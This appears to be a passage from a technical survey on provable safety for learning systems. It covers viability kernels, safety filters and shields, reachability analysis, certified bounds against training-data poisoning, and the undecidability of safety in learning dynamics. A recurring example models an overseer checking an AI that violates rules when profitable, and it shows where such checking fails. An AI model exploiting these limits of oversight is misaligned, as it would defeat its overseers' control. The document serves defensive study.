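The viability kernel assumes that every input to the system is controlled by someone who wants to keep the system safe. Aubin (1988), in *Qualitative Differential Games*, considers two players, Xavier and Yves. Each controls their own state, which limits the states the other may enter. Aubin calls the game playable if it is viable when the players cooperate, meaning that from every permitted joint state, some pair of controls keeps both players within these limits forever.

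Xavier may not be able to count on Yves, so Aubin defines two stronger properties. Xavier has a discriminating control if he has a safe reply to everything Yves might do, and a pure control if a single action is safe whatever Yves does. Only the first requires him to see what Yves does. Suppose two cars must stay exactly side by side. If Xavier sees Yves's speed and can match it at once, he has a discriminating control, but he has no pure control because no single speed is right for every speed Yves might choose. Aubin calls the strongest case, in which every possible path stays within the rules, "winability", which is the same as invariance.

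The discriminating kernel contains the states from which the controller can stay safe whatever a bounded opponent does. Each kernel gives a different answer for the slow overseer with no initial checking and r = 0.05:

| Kernel | What is uncertain | Highest safe violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Viability | Nothing: the AI follows its known rule | 5.5% |
| Discriminating | The AI's loss when caught may be anything from 3 to 4 | 3.4% |
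| Discriminating | The AI may learn up to twice as fast as expected | 0.8% |
| Discriminating | The AI's log odds of violating may rise at a rate of 1 however much the overseer checks | 0% |
| Invariance | The overseer itself may do anything | 0% |

For the second row, the worst case is a loss of 3, which changes the AI's equation to logit(y)' = 1 − 4x. The overseer must then reach a checking rate of 25%, and the extra term becomes 2(0.25 − x)²/r, which equals 2.5. In the third row, the extra term doubles from 2 to 4. In both rows the overseer has a pure control, because raising its checking rate at full speed is best whatever the AI does.

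The fourth row shows that the other guarantees depend on the AI responding to its payoffs. In this game, checking makes violations unprofitable but does not prevent them, so it cannot contain an AI that ignores its payoffs.

*Discriminating domains in differential games*, a 1994 thesis, shows that in one standard setting, no strategy can guarantee safety from a state outside the discriminating kernel. One player drives the state towards a target while the other tries to keep it away, and both may react to past moves but can't foresee future ones. From each state outside the target, exactly one of the players can win whatever the other does.

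Game dynamics also uses a weaker idea, permanence. Peixe (2019), in *Permanence in polymatrix replicators*, calls a biological system permanent if no species dies out under small perturbations. In a replicator equation, the species are strategies. Permanence means that every path with all strategies present eventually stays at least a fixed distance from the edges of the strategy space, where some strategy is absent. Hofbauer and Sigmund (1987), in *Permanence for replicator equations*, argue that in some models this kind of property matters more than whether paths settle down or keep oscillating.

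*Permanence and viability* (Sigmund and Aubin, 1988) discusses the two ideas together and gives a sufficient condition for permanence based on an average Lyapunov function. Permanence concerns the long-run behavior of every path, while viability requires at least one path to be safe at every moment. A permanent system can therefore pass through unsafe states early on. The inspection example isn't permanent under the replicator equation, because a loop that starts very close to the edges of the square comes equally close on every turn. Permanence would also have a drawback there, since it would guarantee that the AI never gives up violating.

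### Why the learning rule no longer matters

A kernel gives us a safety filter. Before each action, the filter computes the state that would follow. If that state is in the kernel, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it substitutes an action that leads into the kernel. By the definition of the kernel, at least one such action exists from every state in it. By induction, a system that starts in the kernel stays there at every step.

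This argument holds whether the proposed actions come from a gradient learner, a neural network halfway through training or a random number generator. Trapping regions and Lyapunov functions depended on the learning rule because they tracked the learner's strategy. The filter restricts only what the learner does in the world, so the learner's parameters can take any values, including ones that would be disastrous without the filter. Removing the filter after training may be dangerous, because the learner may never have had to avoid danger on its own.

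For the slow overseer, the filter accepts any proposed change in the checking rate while the state is inside the kernel. On the part of the edge where x < 0.2, it raises checking at full speed. On the part where y = 0.3, it keeps the checking rate at or above 20%. This protects the system from an overseer who learns in a strange way, but we still need a model of the AI, because the AI's actions don't pass through the filter.

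The filter can use a smaller set than the kernel, as long as some action always keeps the system inside it, but it will then block more actions than necessary. A set that is too large is worse, because the filter may let the system enter a state where the filter has no safe action left to substitute.

A simpler method in reinforcement learning is to subtract a large penalty from the reward whenever the system fails. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove that some finite penalty, and any larger one, is always enough to make the optimal controller both safe and as good as any safe controller can be. To see roughly why, suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the discount factor is 0.99, and any system that leaves the viability kernel fails within 100 steps. Leaving can gain at most 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in discounted reward. The penalty, discounted back to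 the moment of leaving, is at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its full size, so any penalty of 274 or more outweighs the gain.

This result applies only to the final, optimal controller. Learners usually discover a penalty by incurring it, and Massiani, Heim and colleagues say that their work isn't about learning safely.

The optimal controller may also keep the system at the edge of the kernel, where a small disturbance can make failure unavoidable. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025) study learners that earn a bonus for the entropy of their policy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability over actions. In a state with n viable actions, a safe policy can have an entropy of at most ln(n). This limit is 1.39 for four viable actions and 0 for one, so the bonus draws the learner towards states with more viable actions. In their experiments, larger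 bonuses kept the most likely path further from danger and made it more robust to noise in the actions.

The bonus makes the policy give every action some probability, including fatal ones, so no finite penalty makes the policy exactly safe. Above some finite penalty, however, the policy's most likely action in each state is safe, so a designer can deploy a controller that always takes that action. This guarantee also holds only once learning has succeeded.

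### Several learners behind one filter

Computer scientists call a similar filter a shield. They usually compute it in advance from a finite model of the environment, by removing doomed states as described above. A shield works from the first training step, as long as the model is right and the learner starts in a safe state.

With several learners, a central shield needs access to all their proposed actions at once. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis developed an algorithm in 2022 that splits a central shield into separate ones, but splitting can forbid actions that would be safe. If two robots are at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge, a central shield only has to stop them from entering at the same time. Separate shields that cannot communicate must forbid one of the robots from entering in that state, even when the other is waiting.

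In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, Li and Azizan (2024) let agents that share one reward coordinate while they learn. The method requires h(x_t) ≥ 0 at every step t, where x_t is the state of the world and h is negative in unsafe states. Most earlier methods for several learners limit only the expected total penalty for violations. Li and Azizan's theory assumes finitely many states and actions.

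Each agent has two policies, one for the task and one purely for safety. The value of the joint safety policy at a state x is

V(x) = the lowest value of γ^(t+1) h(x_t) over all future steps t,

where the path starts at x and follows the safety policy, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Discounting doesn't change the sign of h, so V(x) is non-negative exactly when the safety policy avoids every unsafe state forever. The states with V(x) ≥ 0 form a controlled invariant set, which lies inside the viability kernel. The invariant action set at x contains every joint action that leads to a state with V ≥ 0.

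Li and Azizan prove that any joint policy that always picks actions from the invariant action sets keeps the state in the controlled invariant set. The proof uses the same induction as for a safety filter. Each permitted action leads to another state in the set, where the policy must again pick a permitted action. The task policy can therefore optimize any reward, and the safety policy only has to exist as a fallback.

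Letting the agents improve their policies without breaking the shared constraint is harder. Suppose both robots are waiting at the bridge. Each may safely enter if the other keeps waiting, but if both update at once, both will enter and collide. Li and Azizan therefore update the agents one at a time, in random order. The first robot may switch to entering, and the second must then choose from the actions that are safe given that choice, so it waits. An agent always has at least one permitted action, because it can keep the one it already has. Updating the agents in turn also takes less computation. With 10 agents and 5 actions each, an update examines 50 actions in each state instead of 5¹⁰ (about 9.8 million) joint actions.

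The drawback is that the agents may miss safe states. Suppose two robots are carrying a beam towards a pit. They can avoid it only by turning together, and if just one turns, the beam falls at once. Neither robot can improve the safety policy alone, so the algorithm may converge on a policy where both keep walking, and never classify the state as safe. The algorithm is then too cautious about entering that state, and it also fails to save robots that start there.

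In the exact version of the algorithm, safety holds during learning as well as at the end. The known safe set never shrinks between iterations, and every intermediate task policy is safe when it starts from any state in that set. But this version computes everything from a known model, so the robots don't learn by trial and error. The guarantee also covers only states that the algorithm has already identified as safe, and at first there may be none. It requires all the agents to comply, as the shared limits of Meng and colleagues did.

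For robots with continuous movements, Li and Azizan replace the exact calculations with neural networks. The networks can't search the invariant action sets, so the algorithm adds an adjustable penalty for actions that seem to leave the safe set. This version loses the strict guarantees. Li and Azizan tested it on three simulated robots, each with its joints divided among two to four agents. On a running robot with a speed limit, the algorithm quickly learned to run too fast and violated the limit heavily before it slowed down. By the end of training, the algorithm generally earned far more reward than two earlier safe methods, with no more violations. The experiments therefore support claims about the final policy but not about training.

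### Learning the kernel itself

All these filters need a model to compute the safe set. Wang and Zhang instead learn the viability kernel from a fixed collection of recorded transitions. They train one neural network for each round of the removal algorithm. A transition counts as a positive example for round k if it involved no violation and ended in a state that the previous network accepted.

The labels are yes-or-no because discounted values like V shrink towards zero when the danger is far away. With a discount factor of 0.95, a violation 100 steps ahead counts for only 0.6% of its size, so a small error in the network's estimate can reverse its sign.

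If a network in this procedure wrongly rejects a state, later rounds can't restore it and may also reject the states that lead to it, whereas a wrongly accepted state may still be rejected later. Wang and Zhang therefore never remove a recorded state in round k if the data show k safe steps after it.

They also prove a conditional guarantee for deterministic systems. Suppose that in a certain set of states, whoever generated the data took an action that stayed safely in the set at least 20% of the time, and that the networks misjudge such probabilities by at most 5 percentage points. If the algorithm keeps only states with an estimated probability of at least 10%, it retains the whole set and ends up with no doomed states. The error bound is hard to meet because it must hold for every state that the previous round kept, including states that don't appear in the data.

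Wang and Zhang tested the method on a simulated car that drives at constant speed around a circular obstacle. They could compute the true kernel numerically for comparison:

| Method | Doomed states accepted | Viable states rejected | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Zhang | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 seconds |
| FISOR, which learns discounted values from the same data | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 seconds |
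| FVI, which knows the car's dynamics | 0.21% | 0.91% | 50 minutes |

Wang and Zhang's method gives the best overall match, but FISOR does better in the first column, which matters most for a safety filter. A filter with an error rate of 0.42% does not prove that the states it accepts are safe, especially as a learner seeking reward may be drawn to exactly the states that the filter wrongly accepts.

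Training on old data causes no new violations, so the safety question arises when the policy is used. A separate network then estimates the probability that each proposed action leads to a viable state. If the estimate is below 99%, the system generates ten candidate actions and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost, even if that action would fail the same test. Across 17 simulated driving and robot tasks, this method had the lowest average cost of the seven compared, but the average was still 0.3 to 0.4 units per episode, above the stated aim of zero.

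*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to keep a learner safe during training. The learner starts with some data and a definition of failure. It trains several models of the environment and treats differences between their predictions as a sign of uncertainty. Inside these models, where failures do no harm, it trains a filter to avoid both failures and regions where the predictions differ. The learner then explores the real environment with the filter in place. The new data extend the region where the models' predictions agree, so the filter becomes less restrictive in the next round.

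The filter divides the space of actions with a flat boundary and replaces any forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. A single vector of length less than 1 defines the boundary. It points towards the permitted actions, and the longer it is, the stricter the filter. For a single control between −1 and 1, a value of 0.5 permits only actions of at least 0, and a value of 0.9 only those of at least 0.8. A value of −0.25 permits everything up to 0.5. During training, the filter is rewarded for each safe step and penalised for strictness, so it learns to intervene no more than necessary.

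Eisele and colleagues define viability over a finite horizon and with high probability, because they assume unbounded noise, which rules out a guarantee over an infinite horizon. They tested the method on a cart that balances a pole while moving to a goal, and on a walking robot with a 17-dimensional state. Over ten runs per task, training with it led to at least 100 times fewer failures than training with the three methods they compared it with. On the cart task, no run had more than one failure. This is the best evidence here for safety during training with an unknown model, though these measurements don't guarantee safety.

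The filter from Eisele and colleagues is also only approximately independent of the policy. It should work for any policy, but they can train it only on samples, which they take from the latest policy with added noise and from pure noise. A policy that behaves very differently from these samples could reach situations where the filter fails.

Other learners would create a further problem for both learned filters, because the data reflect how everyone behaved when the data were collected. If another learner later changes its behaviour in familiar states, the recorded transitions become wrong. The predictions of Eisele and colleagues' models would still agree in those states, since the models all learned from the same outdated data, so the filter would not detect the change until new data arrived.

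## What can reachability analysis say about where a learner may end up?

A learner that relies on outdated data is dangerous until it detects that the data are outdated. A safety argument therefore needs to bound how long detection can take and what estimates the learner might form in the meantime. Reachability analysis can provide both bounds. Engineers mostly use it to keep vehicles and robots away from obstacles, but it also applies to learning if the state includes the learner's estimates or parameters.

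Reachability analysis works forward from a starting point or backward from a target, which here is the unsafe set. Mitchell compared the two and favoured the backward tube for a controller that tries to stay safe. This tube contains the states from which the controller can't keep the system out of the unsafe set for a given time. Extending that time without limit gives a final tube, and *Reachability-Based Safety Guarantees using Efficient Initializations* (2019) takes everything outside it as the safe set.

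### The closest approach to failure

The Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs method assigns every state a number instead of a safe-or-unsafe label. Let l(x) be the signed distance from state x to the unsafe set, positive outside the set and negative inside it. A controller acts to keep l large, and an opponent or disturbance acts to make it small. The value V(x) is the lowest l on the path from x when both act optimally, so it measures how close the system comes to failure.

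The controller can avoid the unsafe set if V(x) is zero or more, but the opponent can force a failure if V(x) is negative. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) explains that the states with V ≥ 0 form the largest possible safe set, because no control can keep the others safe. With no opponent, this set is the viability kernel. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) counts V = 0 as unsafe because its unsafe set includes the boundary.

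In discrete time, we can compute the value by working backwards. If V_k is the value with k steps to go, then

V₀(x) = l(x)

V_{k+1}(x) = min{ l(x), max_u min_d V_k(f(x, u, d)) }.

The controller chooses u, the opponent responds with d, and f gives the next state. Because the opponent moves second, the controller needs what Aubin calls a pure control.

The comparison with l(x) ensures that past failures still count. Without it, a car that hit a pedestrian and drove on would count as safe, because it would end up far from the pedestrian. *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online* (2022) describes the corresponding term in continuous time, which keeps the value negative for any path that has entered the unsafe set.

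We can work through the recursion on a coarse version of the inspection example. Let m be the number of levels by which violations are below their limit, so l = m and a negative m is unsafe. The checking level c runs from 0 to 3. In each round m changes by c − 2, the AI can lower it by one more, and the overseer can raise c by one for the next round. The values are:

| Checking level c | V₀ | V₁ | V₂ | V₃ |
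|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | m | m − 3 | m − 5 | m − 6 |
| 1 | m | m − 2 | m − 3 | m − 3 |
| 2 | m | m − 1 | m − 1 | m − 1 |
| 3 | m | m | m | m |

For example, to get V₂ at c = 0, suppose the AI takes its worst action, which lowers m by 3, while the overseer raises c to 1. At c = 1, V₁ is the new margin minus 2, so V₂ is (m − 3) − 2 = m − 5.

A start with c = 0 and m = 5 has the values 5, 2, 0 and −1, so it looks safe over two rounds but fails in the third. The values then stop changing because the overseer has reached c = 3 by then and can keep the margin from shrinking further. To stay safe with no checking at first, violations must start at least six levels below the limit.

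In continuous time, the recursion becomes the equation

min{ l(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ∇V · f(x, u, d) } = 0,

with V = l at the end of the period. Where V equals l, the system is as close to failure now as it will ever be. Where V is below l, the closest approach is still to come, and V stays constant along the path as long as both sides play their best.

For the slow overseer of the previous section, the viability condition already gives the value V. With distance to the limit measured in log odds, V is logit(0.3) minus the left-hand side of that condition for checking rates below 0.2. Suppose checking starts at zero and can rise by at most 0.05 per unit of time, and violations start at 10%. Then V is −0.65, because violations peak at 45%, which is 0.65 above the limit in log odds. So V also measures how bad an unavoidable failure will be. Most systems have no such formula, so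 engineers compute V numerically on a grid of states, which is feasible only in a few dimensions.

### A learner's estimate as part of the state

Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, applied this method to robots that learn about people nearby. The robot has an estimate θ̂ of something it doesn't know, such as where a person is heading. Each action u by the person changes the person's physical state x and also gives the robot new data:

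x_{t+1} = f_H(x_t, u_t)

θ̂_{t+1} = f_L(θ̂_t, x_t, u_t).

Here f_L is one update of the learning algorithm, such as an application of Bayes' rule or a gradient step. The joint state is z = (x, θ̂), and the person's actions are the input. The robot doesn't control these actions. Treating them as an input means considering every sequence of actions the person might take.

The target can now be something desirable, such as all joint states in which the robot gives the true hypothesis a probability of at least 90%. Let l be the signed distance to this target. If the person helps the robot learn, the recursion is

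V_{k+1}(z) = min{ l(z), min_u V_k(f(z, u)) }.

If a person tries to delay learning, the inner minimum becomes a maximum. In both versions, the time to learn is the shortest time for which V is zero or less, and the two versions give the best-case and worst-case times.

Suppose a robot assigns equal probability to two goals and needs 90% confidence, or odds of 9 to 1. The most revealing action available to the person is three times as likely under the true goal as under the other, while the least revealing is 1.25 times as likely. The robot needs two observations in the best case, because 3² = 9, and ten in the worst, because 1.25⁹ is about 7.5 and 1.25¹⁰ is about 9.3.

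The worst case depends heavily on which actions we allow. If the person can keep taking an action that is equally likely under both goals, the robot may never learn which goal the person has. Bajcsy and colleagues therefore usually allow only actions whose probability under the person's true goal exceeds a threshold.

Their main experiment simulates an autonomous car turning left at a junction without traffic lights. An oncoming car with a human driver may go straight or turn left. The autonomous car follows a contingency plan, which guards against both possibilities up to a branching time and then against only one. If it branches too early, it may commit itself before it knows what the driver will do. Bajcsy and colleagues set the branching time to the longer of the worst-case times for learning the two goals. They compared this with a fixed branching time of about 0.33 seconds and with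 a plan that never branches:

| Plan | Initial belief | Average smallest gap between the cars | Average distance left to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never branch | – | 0.73 m | 6.88 m |
| Branch at 0.33 s | Correct | 0.19 m | 5.13 m |
| Branch at 0.33 s | Uniform | −0.76 m | 6.10 m |
| Branch at 0.33 s | Wrong | −1.55 m | 5.13 m |
| Branch at the worst-case time | Correct | 0.58 m | 2.33 m |
| Branch at the worst-case time | Uniform | 0.55 m | 3.42 m |
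| Branch at the worst-case time | Wrong | 0.54 m | 5.25 m |

A negative gap means a collision. With the computed branching time, the average gap hardly depends on the initial belief, and the car gets closer to its goal than with the plan that never branches. But the standard deviations of these gaps are 0.77 to 0.88 metres, larger than the averages, so the averages don't show that every run was free of collisions. Bajcsy and colleagues included the fixed branching time to show the danger of an uninformed choice, so it isn't a strong baseline.

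The best-case time is also useful for safety, because the robot can't react to a surprise any faster. In a simulated bookstore, the robot assumes that a person is walking to the door and has to notice when this assumption is wrong. Even if the person makes the mistake as obvious as possible, the robot needs between 0.9 and 2.72 seconds to notice it, depending on where the person starts. At the simulated walking speed of 0.6 metres per second, the person can cover 1.6 metres in 2.72 seconds. Detection is slowest in cramped corners, where every possible step is consistent with walking to the door.

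Bajcsy and colleagues computed a forward reachable set for a gradient learner that estimates how strongly a person avoids obstacles, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimate starts at 0.9, the learner needs about 4.7 seconds to reach 0.1, even with the most helpful data. If it starts at 0.25, the learner can reach any other value in under 2.2 seconds. A designer can therefore choose an initial estimate that the learner can correct quickly.

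### Planning around what the robot will learn

The robots in these calculations learn only by watching, but in practice a robot's actions also affect what it learns, and it can choose them partly to gain information. In *Deception Game*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) add the robot's action to the joint system. Their main example is a car approaching a person who is crossing the road. The person may be a pedestrian, who can move at up to 2 metres per second in either direction, or a Segway rider, who can move at up to 8 metres per second in one direction.

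Most earlier safety methods assume that the robot's information stays the same throughout the planning period. If the car guards against both types forever, it is safe but slow. If it trusts its current best guess, it may be unprepared when the guess is wrong. Hu and colleagues instead compute a value for every combination of physical state x and belief b. Writing z = (x, b), the value satisfies

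V(z) = min{ g(x), max{ ℓ(x), max_u min_a V(F(z, u, a)) } }.

Here g is negative in a collision, ℓ is zero or more at the destination, u is the car's action and a is the person's. The function F updates both the physical state and the belief. The full equation also allows for bounded noise. If V is zero or more, the car can reach its destination without a collision.

The set of actions a depends on the car's belief about the person's type. The analysis assumes that the person can take a type's actions only while the car gives that type a probability of at least ε. Hu and colleagues call this assumption the inference hypothesis. It defines a human action bound, the set of human responses for which the guarantee holds. If ε is zero, the car guards against every type at all times.

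Suppose ε is 20% and the car gives the Segway type a probability of 10%. For now, the car can ignore sudden movements at 8 metres per second. Suppose also that some actions available to a pedestrian multiply the odds of the Segway type by 1.5. Two of them raise the odds from 1:9 to 1:4, a probability of 20%, and the car must then allow for movement at Segway speed. The recursion accounts for this in advance, so the car must already be able to cope with that speed after two such observations.

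The person may deliberately keep both types plausible, and the car may act to find out which type the person is. In one simulated run, the person alternated between movements typical of each type. The car turned left, which led the person to move in a way that only a pedestrian would. The car could then safely pass in front of the person.

If the inference hypothesis holds and V is exact, the car has a guaranteed safe strategy from every state with V ≥ 0. Hu and colleagues tested this with 1,000 random simulations per setting. In a five-dimensional version they could compute V accurately on a grid. An 18-dimensional version was too large for that, so they approximated the solution by training neural networks for the car and an adversarial person against each other. The failure rates were:

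| Setting | Trust the likeliest type | Ignore unlikely types | Guard against every type | Deception Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 dimensions, hypothesis holds | 11% | 3.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 5 dimensions, hypothesis broken | 16.4% | 3.7% | 0% | 3.3% |
| 18 dimensions, adversary obeys the hypothesis | 40.7% | 31.2% | 22.3% | 5.7% |
| 18 dimensions, adversary breaks the hypothesis | 62.5% | 51.3% | 8.1% | 36.4% |
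| 18 dimensions, person walks to a goal with some noise | 10.3% | 6% | 5.2% | 0.5% |

In five dimensions the guarantee held in every trial, and the car took 4.73 seconds on average, compared with 6.27 seconds when it guarded against every type. When the person took actions from types to which the car assigned a probability of only 5%, the car failed in 3.3% of trials.

In 18 dimensions the car failed in 5.7% of trials even though the person obeyed the hypothesis. The neural networks only approximate the solution, and some of the random starts may have been impossible to win. When the adversary broke the hypothesis, failures rose to 36.4%, over four times the rate for a car that guarded against every type. But that more cautious car crashed or ran out of time in over 80% of trials against either adversary, so it was hardly a practical alternative.

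Hu and colleagues also replaced Bayes' rule with the Motion Transformer, a neural network that predicts traffic. It produces 64 possible futures at each step, which adds 192 numbers to the eight that describe the two cars. The car trained with this 200-dimensional state avoided a collision that a simpler planner did not. The case study covers only one junction, and Hu and colleagues note that they have no theoretical guarantee when they use reinforcement learning to approximate the value.

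### Every parameter vector that training could reach

Reachable sets are harder to compute for a neural network, which has thousands or billions of parameters, than for a belief about two types, which is a single number. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) presents a method, Abstract Gradient Training, for computing sets that contain every parameter vector a network could reach in training if somebody tampers with its data. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to deleted data and gives more precise bounds.

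The state is now the parameter vector, the input is the training data, and each gradient update is one step. The tamperer may change up to n examples in each batch, either by a limited amount or arbitrarily. For arbitrary changes, training has to clip every component of an example's gradient to between −κ and κ, since a single example could otherwise move the parameters any distance. The analysis fixes the initial parameters, the order of the data and settings such as the learning rate, so a guarantee for one random seed doesn't cover another.

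The simplest version keeps an interval for each parameter. At every update it carries out these calculations:

1. It works forwards through the network in interval arithmetic, to find a range for each output.
2. It works backwards from these outputs to find a range for each example's gradient.
3. It combines the gradients in the batch, assuming for each parameter that the tamperer changed the n examples that affect that parameter most.
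4. It moves the ends of each parameter's interval.

If the average gradient lies between G_L and G_U, and α is the learning rate, the new ends are

θ_L − αG_U and θ_U − αG_L.

The resulting intervals contain every reachable parameter vector, but usually many unreachable ones too. For example, they allow a different set of n examples to be changed for each parameter, which no real tamperer could do. Still, if every vector in the intervals is safe, every permitted dataset leads to a safe network. If this holds after each update, the guarantee covers the whole learning path.

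The intervals cannot shrink, because each update adds α(G_U − G_L) to their width. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) identifies this as a reason such bounds can diverge even when ordinary training converges.

Consider a learner with one parameter that moves a tenth of the way towards each new data value y:

θ ← θ − 0.1(θ − y).

Someone may shift each data value y by up to 0.1 in either direction. The learner gradually forgets old data, so the true range of θ never gets wider than 0.2. Interval arithmetic treats θ and the gradient θ − y as unrelated, so it combines the highest θ with a gradient calculated from the lowest. If w is the current width, the true width after the next step is 0.9w + 0.02, but the computed width is 1.1w + 0.02. After 50 steps the computed width is about 23, more than 100 times the true width.

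Lorenz and colleagues avoid this error by describing a whole update as a set of constraints and finding the exact minimum and maximum of each parameter. This gives the correct width for the one-parameter learner. But with several parameters, the bounds can still widen too quickly, because after each update the method keeps a separate range for each parameter and discards information about which values can occur together.

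Sosnin and colleagues measured both sources of error on a classifier with ten parameters, trained on 128 examples in 14 updates. The tamperer could flip one label. They also tried a linear relaxation, which replaces products of unknowns with linear inequalities and lets yes-or-no choices take fractional values. This makes the problem easier to solve but enlarges the set. The widths below are totals over all ten parameters:

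| Method | Total width | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals, one update at a time | 340 | 2 seconds |
| Exact, one update at a time | 199 | 5 minutes |
| Linear relaxation, all 14 updates together | 208 | 3 minutes |
| Exact, all 14 updates together | 15 | 54 minutes |

Retraining the classifier with every possible flip confirmed that the last method's bounds are as narrow as they can be. Calculating each update exactly removes less than half of the interval method's excess width. Most of the rest comes from losing track of how the parameters are related from one update to the next.

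For larger networks, Sosnin and colleagues use intervals and related linear bounds. Computing these typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. On a dataset of household power use, they bounded a small network's error throughout training, even when the tamperer could make limited changes to all the data. Larger batches narrowed the bounds because the n altered examples had less influence on the average gradient. Higher learning rates and larger networks widened the bounds.

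In their medical example, Sosnin and colleagues first trained a classifier of retinal scans without the rarest disease in the dataset, then trained only its last layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of which showed that disease. With about 600 wrong labels per batch, the guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the original classifier, so with more wrong labels they could no longer guarantee that the extra training helped. On handwritten digits, an older method that trains 3,000 separate models gave stronger guarantees in every setting, but took about 20 hours instead of a few seconds.

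Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026), in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, use reachable parameter sets to bound how much worse a model does on new data than on its training data. In some of their experiments, they train classifiers to detect hate speech from the internal representations of language models such as Gemma-4-E2B, leaving the language models unchanged. Their bounds get looser with more layers and longer training. Nobody in this line of work has bounded the parameters of an entire modern language model during training.

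### Two learners that supply each other's data

All these methods have only one learner. In the Deception Game the person has a fixed type, and in Abstract Gradient Training the dataset exists before training starts. If each learner trains on the other's behaviour, a small change in one can alter all of the other's data, not just n examples per batch. The parameters of both learners then have to be part of the state:

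a_{t+1} = a_t − αG_A(a_t, b_t)

b_{t+1} = b_t − αG_B(a_t, b_t).

Here a and b are the two parameter vectors, and each gradient depends on both because each learner's data come from the other. We could treat the other learner as a tamperer who may supply any data within some limits, but we would then have to prove that it stays within them. Induction may work. Suppose the data stay within the limits as long as both parameter vectors are in some region, and such data keep the parameters in that region at the next step. Then, if both learners start in the region, neither can be the first to leave it.

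This works if the learners influence each other weakly. Suppose two one-parameter learners start at zero. At each step, each learner moves its parameter a tenth of the way towards a target equal to k times the other's parameter plus an error of up to 0.1 in either direction. If we calculate each step exactly, the width of each parameter's range of possible values goes from w to 0.9w + 0.1(kw + 0.2). The width never exceeds 0.4 when k = 0.5, but it grows without limit when k is 1 or more.

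But the bounds may grow even if the learners stay close to where they started. Suppose k is 2, and the first learner moves towards twice the second's parameter while the second moves towards minus twice the first's. Without the errors, the pair would spiral towards zero, getting 8% closer at every step. Even with the errors, it stays within 0.19 of zero forever. The separate ranges still grow by 10% per step, because they include combinations of the two parameters that never occur.

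This method does worse on Czechowski and Oliehoek's two circling learners. Close to the equilibrium, a set of joint states rotates with almost no change in size. After each step, however, the method has to enclose the rotated set in a new, slightly larger box with sides parallel to the axes. Over one full loop, the box's width grows by a factor of about e^{2π}, or 535. Smaller steps don't help, because a loop then takes more of them.

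A method for interacting learners would therefore need to track which values of their parameters can occur together. A disc around the equilibrium, for instance, doesn't grow when it rotates. Sosnin and colleagues describe two options that could be adapted. One is to use polytopes, whose faces needn't be parallel to the axes. The other is to calculate several updates together before simplifying the set, which reduces the error but takes much longer. For two learners, either calculation would have to include both networks, how each produces the other's data, and the order in which they update.

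## Can these guarantees be computed for large systems?

Even for two small learners, tracking how their parameters are related takes far longer than bounding each parameter separately, and the computation time rises steeply with the number of learners and parameters. For some games there is also a limit that no computer can overcome, however fast.

### Games in which safety is undecidable

*No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2022) proves that replicator dynamics on some matrix game can simulate a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. Both players have the same payoff matrix and start with the same strategy, so one list of probabilities describes both.

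The proof starts from a system of differential equations that Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas constructed to study computation in fluid flows. The system simulates a universal Turing machine. Its state moves on a sphere in 18-dimensional space, and its rates of change are polynomials of degree 58. Andrade and colleagues extend the equations to the space around the sphere, adding a term that pulls states towards the sphere. They then shift the sphere so that all coordinates are positive.

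Any polynomial system with positive variables can be rewritten as a replicator equation with more variables. Suppose x'/x = y² and y'/y = x. If we let z₁ = y² and z₂ = x, then z₁'/z₁ = 2z₂ and z₂'/z₂ = z₁. The relative growth rates are now linear in the variables, as payoffs are in a matrix game. Rescaling the variables to probabilities gives the replicator equation, apart from a change of speed that doesn't affect which states a path visits. Each distinct product of powers in the polynomials becomes an action. Andrade and colleagues' bound on the number of actions needed is about 1.25 × 10¹⁷, though they expect the true minimum to be much lower.

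For the dynamics to simulate a machine, every program and input must have a computable starting strategy, and there must be a set of strategies that the path from that start enters exactly when the program halts. If this set is the unsafe set, a method that could decide for every starting strategy whether the path ever becomes unsafe could also decide whether any given program halts on a given input.

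No program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program halts. Suppose a program H could. We could then write a program D that reads another program's code, uses H to predict whether that program halts when given its own code, and does the opposite. Given its own code, D would halt if and only if it doesn't halt, which is a contradiction.

If a path becomes unsafe, a precise enough simulation will eventually show it, so only the safe paths are difficult. Suppose every safe path had a certificate, such as a trapping region or a Lyapunov function, that a program could check. We could then decide whether a path is safe by simulating it while going through all possible certificates one by one, because one of the two searches would eventually succeed. That would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. So whatever kind of checkable certificate we choose, some paths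 in this game are safe forever but have no certificate.

### What the theorem leaves possible

Andrade and colleagues point out that reachability may still be decidable for a specific game. In the inspection example, the conserved quantity Q is enough to decide it for every starting point. Biggar and Papadimitriou give a polynomial-time test of whether a given cycle of pure action combinations is stable under the replicator equation. If no arrow leaves the cycle in the graph of better replies, the cycle is an attractor, whatever the sizes of the payoffs.

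Biggar and colleagues conjecture that fast algorithms exist for finding all the attractors of any game, and for finding the one that a given starting point leads to. Even if they are right, knowing the attractor wouldn't show that the path to it is safe. The conjectures also concern games whose payoffs are all written out. Biggar and Papadimitriou note that for many large games described more compactly, even modest questions about the smallest closed sets are PSPACE-complete, which probably means they take exponential time.

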